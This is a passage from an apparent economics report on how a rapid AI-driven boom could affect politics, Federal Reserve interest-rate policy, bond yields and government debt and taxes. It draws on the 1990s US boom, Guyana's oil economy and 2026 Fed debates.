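The early gains were broad. By 2000, unemployment had fallen to 4% and the poverty rate to 11.3%, from 13.8% in 1995. Pay rose for the worst-paid workers after years of decline. Shareholders did much better until the dot-com crash. In February 1999, a record 71% of Americans told Gallup that they were satisfied with the way things were going in the country. There was no significant movement against computers, and the largest economic protest of the period, in Seattle in late 1999, was against the World Trade Organization.

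Government policy mostly encouraged the boom. Alan Greenspan's Federal Reserve was slow to raise interest rates, and Congress and the Clinton administration chose to leave the internet largely alone. A 1996 law, known as Section 230, protected websites from most lawsuits over what their users posted. In 1997 the administration published a framework for online commerce that called for the private sector to lead, and in 1998 Congress banned new taxes on internet access. Congress did pass a privacy law for children under 13 that year. The Federal Trade Commission asked for a general online privacy law in 2000, but Congress still had not passed one twenty years later.

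Light regulation may have contributed less to the productivity gains than it seems, because the gains came largely from making and using computers, while most of the rules that Congress declined to write concerned websites.

Faster growth, along with earlier tax rises and spending restraint, also turned years of federal deficits into four surpluses, from 1998 to 2001, worth about $560 billion in total. Tax receipts rose to about 20% of GDP in 2000, partly because rising share prices produced large capital gains. The government used most of the surpluses to pay down debt. President Clinton wanted to use future surpluses to protect Social Security, the public pension system, while George W. Bush argued that they belonged to taxpayers.

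In January 2001 the Congressional Budget Office projected surpluses of $5.6 trillion over the next ten years. That May, Congress passed a tax cut of about $1.35 trillion, committing a large share of the expected proceeds of a boom that was already ending. The government instead ran deficits of about $6.1 trillion over those ten years. The tax cut accounted for only part of the reversal; two recessions, two wars, and further tax cuts and spending also contributed.

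Of the four cases, the 1990s boom is the closest to today's United States, with similar institutions and a new information technology. However, computers then took over parts of jobs while employers competed for staff, and few people thought that the internet could cause a catastrophe. Public goodwill towards technology firms may have depended on both of these conditions.

### Guyana since 2019

Guyana, a South American country of about 800,000 people, began producing oil at the end of 2019. Its economy grew by 62.3% in 2022, the highest rate in the world, according to the International Monetary Fund (IMF, 2023). Growth averaged 47% a year from 2022 to 2024, based on figures in the IMF's *Guyana 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2025), well above the threshold for explosive growth. The non-oil economy grew by only 12% to 13% a year in 2023 and 2024, which is still faster than China's. Overall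 growth slowed in 2025, to 15.4% according to the World Bank's briefing *Guyana* (April 2026), while *Guyana set to remain Caribbean's fastest-growing economy* (Guyana's Department of Public Information, 2026) cites an IMF figure of 19.3%.

Nobody knows how widely Guyanese households have shared in the boom. GDP per person reached about $31,600 in 2025, but the World Bank has no usable poverty figure from after 2000. Foreign oil companies take a large part of the income. In Guyana's main oil area, they pay a 2% royalty and may keep up to 75% of the oil to cover their costs, then split the rest equally with the government. When costs reach that limit, the government receives $14.50 of every $100 of oil. It has asked for better terms on new areas, including a 10% royalty. It also disputes some of the costs ExxonMobil has claimed, and the IMF wants the two sides to settle quickly, through arbitration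 if necessary, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *IMF urges Guyana to resolve Exxon cost-oil disputes, strengthen oversight* (2026).

Guyana prepared for its oil money in 2019, before oil production began, by setting up a savings fund called the Natural Resource Fund, with legal limits on government withdrawals. Parliament replaced the law in 2021 and raised the limit in 2024. Withdrawals then rose by 55% in 2025, and the fund ended the year with $3.25 billion, only slightly more than the $3.1 billion it held a year earlier. The government still ran deficits in each of these years because it spent heavily on roads, hospitals and other projects. The World Bank warns that faster withdrawals could encourage waste, raise inflation and make other industries less competitive.

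The government has also paid people directly. In late 2024 it gave more than 600,000 adults 100,000 Guyanese dollars (about US$480) each, according to the Guyana Chronicle's *Provisions made for $100,000 cash grants for Guyanese 18 years and older* (2026). The IMF called the payment a one-off and thought it should have gone to the poor. But every major party promised a grant in the 2025 election, according to Cato's *Highly Anticipated Cash Grant Distribution Exercise to Begin Next Week* (2026), and the government paid another in 2026. One opposition MP said it should have been twice as large. Another opposition leader, Aubrey Norton, called the grants "band-aids on a deep wound" and wanted higher wages instead, according to Dey's *Norton Urges PPP/C Gov’t to Prioritize Genuine, People-Centered Governance Over Superficial Statistics* (2026).

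By September 2026, war in the Middle East had pushed up oil prices, and Guyana's government expected its deposits of oil revenue for the year to be more than double the budgeted amount. The expected windfall prompted Christopher Ram, an accountant and lawyer, to call for a further 170,000 Guyanese dollars for every adult, according to Kaieteur News' *Govt. must pay $170,000 extra cash grant to citizens* (2026).

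Arguments over fairness have also changed Guyana's party system. We Invest in Nationhood, a three-month-old party that promised to spread the oil wealth, won a quarter of the vote in the 2025 election and did especially well with young and poorer voters, according to AS/COA, a policy organisation that covers the Americas. The governing party still won comfortably, with 36 of 65 seats to the new party's 16, according to International IDEA's *Guyana* (2025). Foreign observers complained that the governing party had used public resources to influence voters, including by opening many public projects before the vote, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Guyanese President Irfaan Ali claims election victory* (2025).

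Guyana's oil boom resembles an AI boom more than the other cases do in that the new income comes from expensive equipment that employs few people. Most citizens can therefore share in it only through public spending, cash payments or jobs elsewhere in the economy. But oil put nobody out of work, as AI might. Guyana's government also has a claim on the oil because it lies under the country's waters, whereas many countries that use AI will have neither the developers nor the data centres within their borders.

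### How long protection took

The dates below involve some judgement about when each problem began and when the government first did something effective about it.

| Problem | Starting point | First effective response | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame-breaking in Britain | first attacks, 1811 | death penalty, 1812 | 1 year |
| Child labour in British mills | Arkwright's mill, 1771 | inspected factories, 1833 | 62 years |
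| Deaths in Chinese coal mines | reforms begin, 1978 | provincial death ceilings, 2004 | 26 years |
| Air pollution in Chinese cities | reforms begin, 1978 | binding targets, 2013 | 35 years |
| Saving Guyana's oil income | first oil, late 2019 | savings fund, early 2019 | none |

Governments moved fast when property was under attack or when they were planning for money they knew was coming, but slowly when the people being hurt had little political power and stopping the harm might slow growth. Enforcing a law was often harder than passing it. Britain had factory laws for three decades before it had factory inspectors, and China had an environmental law for more than three decades before it seriously enforced one. Even rules set early can be loosened. Guyana's Parliament raised the limit on withdrawals from the country's oil fund after about five years.

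Delays this long would do much more harm in a faster boom. China's economy grew roughly tenfold in the 26 years before the death ceilings. At 30% a year, an economy would grow tenfold in under nine years. If governments took as long as China's did to introduce effective rules, AI would have changed the economy far more by then.

### Does growth make people more tolerant?

Benjamin Friedman, an economist at Harvard, argued in *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005) that rising living standards make societies more open, tolerant and democratic. He thinks people judge how well they are doing by comparing themselves with their own past and with other people. When most people are clearly better off than before, they worry less about how they compare with others and are readier to extend rights to minorities, welcome immigrants and help the poor. When incomes stagnate, other people's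 progress starts to look threatening. Because the comparison with the past depends on growth rather than wealth, even a rich country can become intolerant if it stops growing.

Friedman draws much of his evidence from US history. The civil rights laws of the 1960s came during a long boom, and Southern states stripped black citizens of the vote in a period that included the depression of the 1890s. The obvious counterexample, which Friedman accepts as an exception, is the Great Depression, when Americans responded with the New Deal, a large expansion of help for the poor and unemployed. The 1920s also fit poorly, because Congress almost closed the country to immigrants from southern and eastern Europe in 1924, while the economy was growing. One could fairly reply that farmers were struggling and did not share in the boom, but this makes the thesis harder to test, since critics then need to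 know whose living standards were rising.

Statistical studies give little support to the part of the thesis about democracy. In *Income and Democracy*, Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and colleagues (2008) found that richer countries are more democratic, but that countries did not tend to become more democratic as they got richer. In *Rain and the Democratic Window*, Markus Brückner and Antonio Ciccone (2011) found that democracy in sub-Saharan Africa tended to improve after droughts reduced incomes. They suggest that hard times make revolt more likely, so rulers offer concessions.

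Britain's Parliament extended the vote to much of the middle class in 1832, after three decades of flat wages. The economists Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found that places near the Swing riots of 1830-31 were more likely to elect supporters of reform. Fear of revolution explains the 1832 reform better than contentment does. Benjamin Friedman's argument that rising living standards make societies more open and democratic fits the next few decades better, when wages rose, mass protest faded, and Parliament gave the vote to many urban working men in 1867.

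China fits Friedman's argument less well. Living standards rose for most people for more than thirty years, and many gained more freedom over where to live and work, but the Communist Party kept its monopoly on power. In the United States, Gallup found that approval of marriage between black and white people rose from 48% in 1994 to 65% in 2002, as Friedman would expect during a boom. But approval kept rising through years of much slower growth, reaching 94% by 2021, so the boom may have contributed little to the earlier increase. The evidence from Guyana is mixed. A new party broke into a political system long divided by race, which might reflect growing tolerance, but it won support by appealing to people who felt left out of the country's boom.

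The evidence therefore gives little reason to expect faster growth to make a country democratic. It is more plausible that growth makes people more tolerant, but only if most of them see their own lives improve. AI could raise GDP quickly while wages stood still, as they did in Britain from 1800 to 1830. By Friedman's argument, we should then expect more resentment.

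## How would central banks respond?

A central bank tries to keep inflation low, mainly by setting the policy rate, a short-term interest rate. When it raises the rate, borrowing costs more, households and firms spend less, and sellers find it harder to raise prices. The US central bank, the Federal Reserve (the Fed), aims for 2% inflation and the highest employment the economy can sustain. A committee with 12 voting members sets its policy rate.

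AI should eventually lower inflation by letting firms produce more at lower cost, but the spending on AI comes before the extra output. Suppose that firms in a $30 trillion economy raise their yearly spending on data centres by $300 billion, and that hopes for AI add $10 trillion to the value of shares. Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Fed, estimated in early 2000 that Americans eventually spend three or four cents of each extra dollar of share wealth. At that rate, shareholders would spend another $300 billion to $400 billion. Demand would be about 2% higher before AI had helped anyone produce more, although some of the money would go on imports. Electricians, chipmakers and power companies could charge more. If AI later allowed the same workers to produce 5% more, inflation would tend to fall, but the central bank has to set interest rates before it knows whether that will happen.

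In *Economic Outlook and Supply-Side (Dis)Inflation Dynamics* (2026), the Fed's vice chair, Philip Jefferson, accepts that AI might greatly increase what the economy can produce, but warns that demand could raise inflation first unless the Fed acts to offset it. In *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality* (2026), Alberto Musalem, who heads the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, compares AI to a "news shock", in which people learn that they will probably be richer and start spending the extra income now.

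### Why lasting growth means higher interest rates

The neutral rate is the real interest rate that neither stimulates nor restrains an economy at full employment with stable inflation. ("Real" means after subtracting expected inflation.) A simple relation links real interest rates to growth in the long run:

r = ρ + θg

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the yearly growth of consumption per person. ρ (rho) is impatience, the return people want for waiting a year even if they will be no richer by then. θ (theta) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. Someone who becomes 10% richer values an extra dollar about 10% less if θ is 1, and nearly 20% less if θ is 2. Someone who expects to be much richer next year has little reason to save and good reason to borrow, so interest rates must rise until enough people are willing to lend.

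The table assumes that ρ is 1%.

| Growth of consumption | Real interest rate if θ = 1 | Real interest rate if θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | 5% |
| 4% | 5% | 9% |
| 10% | 11% | 21% |

Real interest rates have usually been lower than this relation predicts, partly because it ignores uncertainty, so the differences between the rows are more useful than the levels. A jump from 2% to 4% growth would raise the neutral rate by 2 to 4 percentage points. A jump to 10% would raise it by 8 to 16 points, which would also make government debt far more expensive. If a central bank left its policy rate alone after such a jump, borrowing would be very cheap for people who were already eager to borrow, and inflation would follow.

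How AI-driven growth affects interest rates depends on whether the faster growth lasts. Musalem distinguishes a temporary gain in productivity from a lasting one. A temporary gain cuts firms' costs without giving people reason to expect much higher incomes later, so inflation falls and the central bank may be able to cut rates. If productivity keeps growing faster, households spend more now because they expect higher incomes, and firms rush to invest. The extra demand can outweigh the fall in costs, and the central bank may have to raise rates.

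Inequality could weaken the effect, because rich people save more of their income than poor people do. If AI shifts income towards owners of capital, total saving rises and the neutral rate falls. The relation above leaves this out because it is based on a single average consumer.

### Do investors expect a jump?

If faster growth means higher real interest rates, long-term bond yields should show whether investors expect it. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, apply this idea to AI that would either push world growth above 30% a year or cause human extinction. The prospect of extinction also raises real interest rates, because people don't save for a future they don't expect to see. A 1% yearly risk of extinction would add about one percentage point to those rates.

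They found that higher expected growth went with higher real interest rates in each of several tests. For the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, they used inflation-linked bonds, which show real rates directly, and compared those rates with growth over the following 10, 15 and 20 years. They also compared changes in real rates with changes in professional forecasts of long-term growth, and with unexpected changes in growth prospects inferred from patents. For 89 countries, they calculated real rates by subtracting forecasters' expected inflation from ordinary bond yields.

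The evidence is weaker than the number of countries suggests. The US bond data start in 1999 and the growth data end in 2022, so only four starting years are followed by a full 20 years of growth data, and those four periods overlap almost entirely. The paper warns that its data points are not independent. None of these countries came close to growing 30% a year for decades, so applying the link to transformative AI means extrapolating far beyond the data.

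In a January 2023 post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded from low 30- to 50-year real interest rates that transformative AI was probably decades away, unless markets were badly wrong. But a modest chance of transformative AI would raise rates only slightly. Suppose investors see a 10% chance that, within 30 years, either humanity dies out or growth makes everyone so rich that an extra dollar hardly matters. In both cases a bond maturing then would be nearly worthless to its owner, so its price today should be about 10% lower. That raises its annual yield by only about 0.35 percentage points. A 50% chance would raise it by 2.3 points. Low yields are therefore good evidence that most investors do not confidently expect transformative AI, but they do little to show that investors dismiss it.

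Other economists doubt that the expectation of transformative AI would raise interest rates. Nicholas Decker, in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), points out that growth brings better goods as well as more of them. A patient whose disease will become curable in ten years has reason to save, because a dollar will then buy something that no amount of money can buy today. Caleb Maresca of New York University built a model in which people differ and AI automates most labour. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth in the model rises from 2% to 11% while the interest rate on safe assets falls to nearly zero. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to more than 20%, so they are willing to give up a great deal of income for safety. If Maresca is right, bond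 yields could stay low even while investors expect very rapid growth.

*Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines bond yields around 15 dates in 2023 and 2024 when leading developers released new AI models. Yields on US government bonds fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average and were still lower 15 trading days later. In the paper's simple model, this means that investors came to expect slower growth, or thought extinction or near-limitless wealth less likely. On the second reading, each release cut investors' estimate of the yearly probability of those extreme outcomes by about 0.13 percentage points.

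That seems too large for AI news alone. Fifteen falls would add up to two percentage points a year, so investors would have needed to start 2023 with a very high estimate. Three of the releases also came in November and December 2023, when yields were dropping because investors had begun to expect the Fed to cut rates. The method averages across dates to reduce the effect of such coincidences, but 15 dates is a small sample.

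In Andrews and Farboodi's model, the prospect of extinction and the prospect of near-limitless wealth have the same effect on bond prices. A central bank could take a rise in long-term real yields as a sign that the neutral rate had gone up, but it could not tell from the rise which of the two outcomes investors expected.

### What Greenspan's Fed did

Both sides of the current argument can find support in the boom of the late 1990s. In 1996, US unemployment was falling and standard models implied that inflation would soon rise. Several of Fed chair Alan Greenspan's colleagues wanted to raise interest rates, but he resisted. He suspected that official statistics were missing a surge in productivity, because they showed output per hour falling in much of the service sector while profits were healthy. The Fed kept its policy rate at 5.25% from early 1996 until March 1997, then raised it to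 5.5% and left it there for the rest of the year. Unemployment fell below 5%, yet inflation also fell, and later data confirmed that productivity growth had picked up.

Supporters of low rates can say that a more cautious Fed would have kept people out of work to prevent inflation that never came. But Greenspan did not cut rates in response to higher productivity. As Musalem points out, the policy rate stayed above 5% while core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, fell from about 3% towards 2%. The real policy rate was therefore above 3%. The Fed cut rates in late 1998 because of a financial crisis that had spread from Asia to Russia and then brought down a large American hedge fund.

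Greenspan had been right about productivity in 1996, but by 1999 he was worried about demand. He argued that the promise of higher productivity had pushed up share prices, and that shareholders were spending their gains faster than the economy could supply the goods. He concluded that the boom still required higher interest rates, and the Fed raised its policy rate six times between June 1999 and May 2000, from 4.75% to 6.5%. Technology shares began to crash in March 2000, and a recession started a year later.

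Musalem says the Fed of the 1990s also had help from expanding global trade, improving public finances and falling commodity prices, and that these forces are now absent or reversed. He also points to the 1970s as a warning. The Fed overestimated productivity growth then, inflation took hold, and ending it took a severe recession.

### The argument at the Fed in 2026

Kevin Warsh, who became the Fed's chairman in May 2026, has long argued that AI could make the economy efficient enough to grow faster without more inflation (Rugaber, *Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact*). By February 2026, several of his future colleagues had already rejected the idea that AI justified lower rates. *Fed sees AI lifting neutral interest rate* (The Star, 2026) noted that their view would put them at odds with the Trump administration and with Warsh, then its nominee.

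Jefferson argued that a lasting rise in productivity growth would probably raise the neutral rate, at least for a time, because consumers would save less and firms would invest more. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, agreed in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (2026), and said he had modestly raised his own estimate of the long-run neutral rate in 2025. He also warned that AI investment could raise inflation in the short term, for example if data centres needed more electricity than the grid could deliver. He concluded that the AI boom was "unlikely to be a reason for lowering policy rates."

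Lisa Cook, another Fed governor, thought that AI investment might already have raised the neutral rate, but that the rise could reverse once the productivity gains arrived or if AI increased inequality (*Opening Remarks for the "AI and Productivity across the Economy" Panel*, 2026). She also saw a problem that interest rates cannot fix. If, for example, AI displaced 500,000 call-centre workers while firms building data centres were short of electricians, lower interest rates would worsen the shortage and give the firms that had automated their call centres little reason to rehire. The Fed would have to accept either the unemployment or more inflation.

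Inflation then made the argument more urgent. The Fed's preferred measure of prices rose 2.9% over 2025, by Jefferson's estimate, and 3.7% in the year to June 2026. Cook (2026), in the speech *Economic Outlook*, blamed two unexpected shocks for the rise that year. The conflict in the Middle East had raised energy prices, and AI construction had raised the prices of chips, other high-tech equipment, software and utilities. Core goods prices were rising at a 5% annual pace. She expected the pressure to continue because companies had announced more than $1.5 trillion of data-centre projects and built only a small part of them. In the speech, she did not estimate how much of the inflation was due to AI.

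Warsh himself took a stern line on inflation in *In Our Time* (Warsh, 2026), his August speech at the Fed's annual gathering in Jackson Hole. He said that the potential for much higher growth was increasing, but that prices should be the Fed's main concern. He put inflation at 3.7% over 12 months and 4.1% over the latest six. He also attributed more than half of the year's growth in business investment to AI construction, and said that he would be "hard pressed" to describe financial conditions as restrictive.

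On 16 September, the Fed raised its policy rate by a quarter of a percentage point. CBS News' *What the Fed's interest rate hike reveals about Warsh, Trump and inflation* (2026) described it as the first rise in more than three years and linked it to the continuing war with Iran. A month later, in Bangkok, Warsh connected the surge in AI investment to inflation pressure, according to *Warsh touts US economic resilience, keeps coy on next rate move* (Almazora, 2026).

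On 28 October, however, the committee voted 10 to 2 to keep the rate between 3.75% and 4%. Cook and Beth Hammack, who heads the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, wanted another rise. The Business Times' *After Fed's expected hold on rates, Warsh paints sanguine picture* reports that Warsh thought the September rise was already working and pointed to how sensitive AI investment had become to interest rates. Business Today's *US Fed holds interest rates steady, plans reduced rate setting meetings* reports that he did not think the economy was overheating and said that productivity gains, including some from before the AI boom, might allow faster growth without inflation.

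Inflation sped up again in October, with smartphone prices rising at a record pace. Rugaber reports that many of Warsh's colleagues then signalled support for further interest rate rises, including one at the next decision in December.

Warsh and his colleagues disagree more about the next few years than about the distant future. Like Warsh, Barr thinks that a lasting boost to productivity would let wages and output grow faster without extra inflation. But he denies that this calls for lower rates, and standard theory supports his view. Warsh has said that AI might keep growth well above its long-run average. If households and firms come to believe that, they will want to borrow and spend more, and the neutral rate will rise.

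The present facts also favour Barr, Jefferson and Cook. Chip and electricity prices have risen, whereas AI's contribution to productivity is still small or hard to detect. St. Louis Fed staff put the chance that the US was in a period of high productivity growth at only 25% in early 2026. Monetary policy is also much looser than it was under Greenspan. With inflation at 3.7% and the policy rate between 3.75% and 4%, the real rate is barely above zero. To match the real rate of the late 1990s, the Fed would need a policy rate of nearly 7%.

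Musalem thinks the Fed should restrain demand now and cut rates later if the productivity gains arrive. This could mean fewer jobs and less investment in the meantime, and higher borrowing costs might slow the spread of AI. But he thinks it would be worse for the Fed to tolerate high inflation while waiting for gains that do not come, because people may then stop believing that inflation will return to 2%. Lenders would then demand higher long-term interest rates, which would discourage the investment that low rates were meant to encourage.

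### The task force and its scenarios

In June, Warsh announced five task forces to reform the Fed (Washington Examiner, *Warsh announces five task forces to overhaul Fed*, 2026). One, on productivity and jobs, studies what AI and other new technologies mean for inflation and employment. The Federal Reserve's *Productivity and Jobs* (2026) lists its three leaders, who all have ties to AI firms. Marc Andreessen co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. Asha Sharma is an executive at Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI. Charles Jones, a Stanford economist on leave at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has done work on bottlenecks that suggests AI's effects will take decades.

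They know the technology well, and Warsh told Congress that he wanted outsiders to add to the Fed's expertise, according to FedScoop. But AI developers and their investors gain from low interest rates, so they benefit if the Fed believes AI will bring inflation down by itself. The risk of bias is limited for now because the task force has no vote on interest rates, and Warsh said in August that its recommendations would have no bearing on current decisions. Bias would matter more if the Fed later adopted the task force's view of how fast the economy could safely grow.

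On 16 November, Warsh opened the task force's conference in San Francisco with three scenarios that Fed staff had begun to model. He stressed that they were illustrations, not forecasts, according to Asianet Newsable's *Fed's Warsh Says Super Intelligence Could Transform the US Economy*. The last column below is based on this section's arguments rather than his speech.

| Scenario | What happens | Likely effect on interest rates |
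|---|---|---|
| Shared gains | growth stays above its long-run average, and the economy stays near full employment | a higher neutral rate |
| Disruption | growth rises, but automation pushes unemployment up | a conflict between fighting inflation and supporting jobs |
| Disappointment | AI investments earn too little, shares fall and the economy slows | cuts |

Many of Warsh's colleagues worry most about a scenario that is not among these, in which construction raises prices for years before productivity improves. Rugaber notes that Warsh did not mention inflation in the speech. Barr's scenarios from February were similar, but he went further in describing what might happen if AI disappointed. He compared it with the overbuilding of American railways in the late 19th century, when bankruptcies weakened the banks that had lent to the railways. In a bust like that, a central bank would have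 to support the financial system as well as cut rates.

Warsh, who had still said "artificial intelligence" in August, called the technology "super intelligence" throughout. The Standard reports that President Trump prefers this term, and the administration uses it in its agreements with AI companies. AI researchers usually reserve the word for systems that far surpass people at almost everything, but Warsh applied it to AI tools already in use. The new name makes a large jump in growth sound closer than it appears from the productivity figures.

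### A central bank outside the United States

The Bank of Canada raised its policy rate on the same day in October that the Fed left its own unchanged. Analysts at Standard Chartered contrasted Canadian worries about oil prices with Warsh's lack of concern, so the rise was probably not a response to AI. But the Bank of Canada's governor, Tiff Macklem, had already taken a position close to Jefferson's. In a September 2024 speech, he argued that AI might raise demand faster than supply in the short run, pushing inflation up before productivity gains brought it down.

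An American AI boom could be awkward for central banks in countries like Canada. Chips and copper trade on world markets, so demand from American data centres raises their prices everywhere. Capital also moves across borders, so higher real interest rates in the United States tend to raise them elsewhere. If Canadian firms adopted AI more slowly than American ones, the Bank of Canada would face both pressures years before Canada produced much extra output.

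## What would governments do with taxes, spending and debt?

Faster growth should help public finances by raising tax revenue without any change in tax rates. But it would also raise interest rates, and it could shift income from workers, who pay most of the tax, to owners of capital, who pay less. Politicians might also spend the extra revenue before it arrived.

The most detailed estimates are for the United States. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) starts from a Congressional Budget Office (CBO) projection that federal debt will rise from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% in 2056. CBO already assumes that AI will add 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. The paper then adds four scenarios with a stronger AI boom.

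| Scenario | Extra TFP growth per year | Effect on work | Who gets the extra income | Debt in 2056 (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBO projection | none | none | – | 175 |
| 1. Everyone gains | 0.5 points | none | everyone, in proportion to income | 136 |
| 2. Inequality rises | 0.5 points | none | the richest fifth | 126 |
| 3. Jobs lost, new ones appear | 0.5 points | 2% fewer workers | the richest fifth | 126 |
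| 4. Capital wins | 1 point | 6% fewer workers | owners of capital in the richest fifth | 126 |

The booms in these four scenarios are small. After 30 years, GDP is 16% higher than it would otherwise have been in the first three and 35% higher in the fourth, or about half a percentage point and one percentage point of extra growth a year. Only the fourth reaches the bottom of the range for a modest jump. Debt still rises from today's level in all four.

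Debt falls further in the second scenario than in the first because the richest fifth of households pay about 26% of their income in federal tax, compared with 21% for all households. The third scenario has the same debt as the second only because Dynan and colleagues assume that other people make up for the lost labour by working longer or becoming more skilled. They also leave out the cost of supporting the people who lose their jobs, about 3 million at any one time. By comparison, competition from Chinese imports eliminated 1.5 to 2 million US manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2007.

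### Why most of the saving may never arrive

In the first scenario, half a percentage point of extra productivity growth lowers debt in 2056 by 39 percentage points of GDP. Spending that grows more slowly than the economy accounts for 30 of those points, and higher tax revenue accounts for only 2. The other 7 come from existing debt shrinking relative to a larger economy, after allowing for higher interest rates.

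Social Security pensions account for part of this. A new retiree's pension depends on past wages, so it rises with productivity, but once she has retired it rises only with prices. Suppose her pension starts at 40% of the average wage. After twenty years, it will be worth 30% of the average wage if wages grow 1.5% a year faster than prices, and 27% if they grow 2% faster. She can still buy as much as before, but she has fallen further behind people who work, and the government spends a smaller share of GDP on her.

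The projection also assumes that some other spending grows more slowly than GDP. Fewer people would be poor enough to qualify for Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. Discretionary spending, which Congress sets each year and which pays for defence, roads and research, would fall from 6.1% of GDP in 2025 to 4.5% in 2056.

Dynan and colleagues doubt that politicians would let this happen. Federal revenue has shown no trend relative to GDP for sixty years, and the same is true of non-defence discretionary spending and of spending on benefits other than Social Security and the main health programmes. Defence spending has shown no trend for thirty years. One good reason for spending to keep up with GDP is that the government has to pay soldiers and scientists more when private employers raise wages. Median income, after inflation, is more than 50% higher than it was half a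 century ago, but this has not made voters much more willing to accept tax rises or benefit cuts.

In the extreme case, where all spending kept pace with GDP, the saving would shrink from 39 points to about 9, and debt would reach roughly 166% of GDP. The Social Security part of the saving is fairly safe, because pensions lag behind wages unless Congress changes the law. Congress votes on discretionary spending every year, so the saving there depends on it choosing restraint each time. The 2001 tax cut, which committed much of a projected surplus that never appeared, suggests that it may not.

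### Debt, interest and growth

Economists measure debt relative to GDP because a larger economy can support more of it. The ratio changes each year as follows:

next year's debt ratio = this year's ratio × (1 + r) / (1 + g) + primary deficit

Here r is the average interest rate on the debt and g is the growth rate of GDP, both including inflation. The primary deficit is spending other than interest minus revenue, as a share of GDP. If r equals g, interest raises the ratio of debt to GDP exactly as fast as growth lowers it, so the ratio rises only by the primary deficit.

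The table starts with debt at 100% of GDP and a primary deficit of 2% each year.

| Growth of GDP | Interest rate | Debt after ten years (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4% | 120 |
| 6% | 4% | 101 |
| 6% | 6% | 120 |
| 6% | 8% | 142 |
| 4% | 6% | 143 |

Two extra percentage points of growth would lower the ratio of government debt to GDP by 19 points after ten years if interest rates stayed the same, but would not lower it at all if interest rates rose by the same amount. If rates rose twice as much as growth, as they would in the long run if people valued extra income much less as they got richer, the ratio would end up higher than it would have been without the boom. The table overstates how quickly this would happen because it applies the new rate to all the debt at once, whereas existing bonds keep their old rates until they mature.

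CBO expects interest rates to rise by roughly as much as productivity growth does. If they did not rise at all, debt in the first scenario would be another 12 points of GDP lower by 2056. At the extreme, with the same primary deficit, the 11% growth and near-zero interest rate in Caleb Maresca's model would cut debt from 100% of GDP to about 50% in ten years.

The most awkward case for a finance minister is the last row of the table, where investors expect an AI boom and push up interest rates, but the growth has not yet come. Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in the IMF report *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, think this matters most for countries that already have large debts.

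The credit-rating agency Moody's warned in February 2026 that governments would have to pay for power grids, water systems and support for workers before any windfall, as Bove (2026) reports in *Before AI gains materialize*. China's state grid companies, for example, plan to spend 5 trillion yuan, about 4% of the country's GDP, on expansion for AI and data centres. State-owned firms often hold debts like these outside the government's own budget, but the government may have to pay if the projects fail. However, the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, preliminarily estimates that AI will reduce US deficits by $400 billion by 2035, little more than 1% of one year's GDP.

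### When income moves from workers to owners

Most rich countries tax labour income considerably more heavily than capital income, as Ieong, Saputra and colleagues point out in *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*. In the United States, payroll taxes fall only on earnings, and most personal income tax also comes from wages. If AI raises profits but not pay, GDP can grow much faster than tax revenue.

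Dynan and colleagues' fourth scenario shows how much the tax rate on capital income matters. They estimate that income from new investments that earn just enough to be worthwhile is taxed at about 10%, because firms can deduct much of the cost. Exceptional profits and income from existing assets are taxed at about 28%, including corporate and capital gains tax. They assume that new capital income is split equally between the two kinds, which gives an average rate of 19%, and lower this to 15% to allow for evasion. That is 42% below the rate the richest fifth pay on their income as a whole. As a result, debt falls no more than in the second scenario, even though growth is twice as fast. If the same income had gone to both labour and capital within the richest fifth, debt would have fallen by 94 points, to well below today's level.

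A government does not always collect less money when capital's share of income rises. In an economy with $60 of wages taxed at 25% and $40 of capital income taxed at 15%, revenue is $21. Suppose AI then adds $30 of output.

| What happens | Wages | Capital income taxed at home | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $60 | $40 | $21.00 |
| Owners receive all the extra output | $60 | $70 | $25.50 |
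| Wages also halve, and domestic owners gain | $30 | $100 | $22.50 |
| Wages halve, and foreign owners gain | $30 | $40 | $13.50 |

Revenue rises in the second and third rows, though it falls as a share of GDP. The higher revenue is enough for a government whose costs stay the same, but too little for one that has to support people whose wages have halved. The government in the last row loses over a third of its revenue, because it no longer collects tax on the lost wages and cannot tax the profits.

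How much governments can raise from taxing labour depends on how much work people keep. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) shows that the maximum revenue from these taxes, as a share of output, approaches zero as capital's share of income approaches 100%. But capital's share may level off well below 100%. Dynan and colleagues cite earlier work in which it levels off even under nearly complete automation, because the few tasks left to people become scarce and well paid.

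### What governments could tax instead

Korinek and Lockwood think that governments should turn first to taxing consumption. Suppose a person has $100 and can earn 5% by saving it for a year. Under a 25% sales tax, she can buy goods worth $80 now or $84 next year, so waiting still earns her 5%. A 20% tax on investment income would leave her with only 4%, which discourages saving. People would also pay the sales tax when they spend wealth they built up before it began.

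A broad consumption tax would raise a lot of revenue. US households' spending is about two thirds of GDP, so a 10% tax on all of it would raise roughly 6% of GDP. Real consumption taxes raise less because they have many exemptions. The tax takes a larger share of income from poor people, who spend most of what they earn. A government could correct this by exempting a basic amount of spending or by sending everybody a payment from the proceeds. The tax does not apply to profits that owners keep reinvesting.

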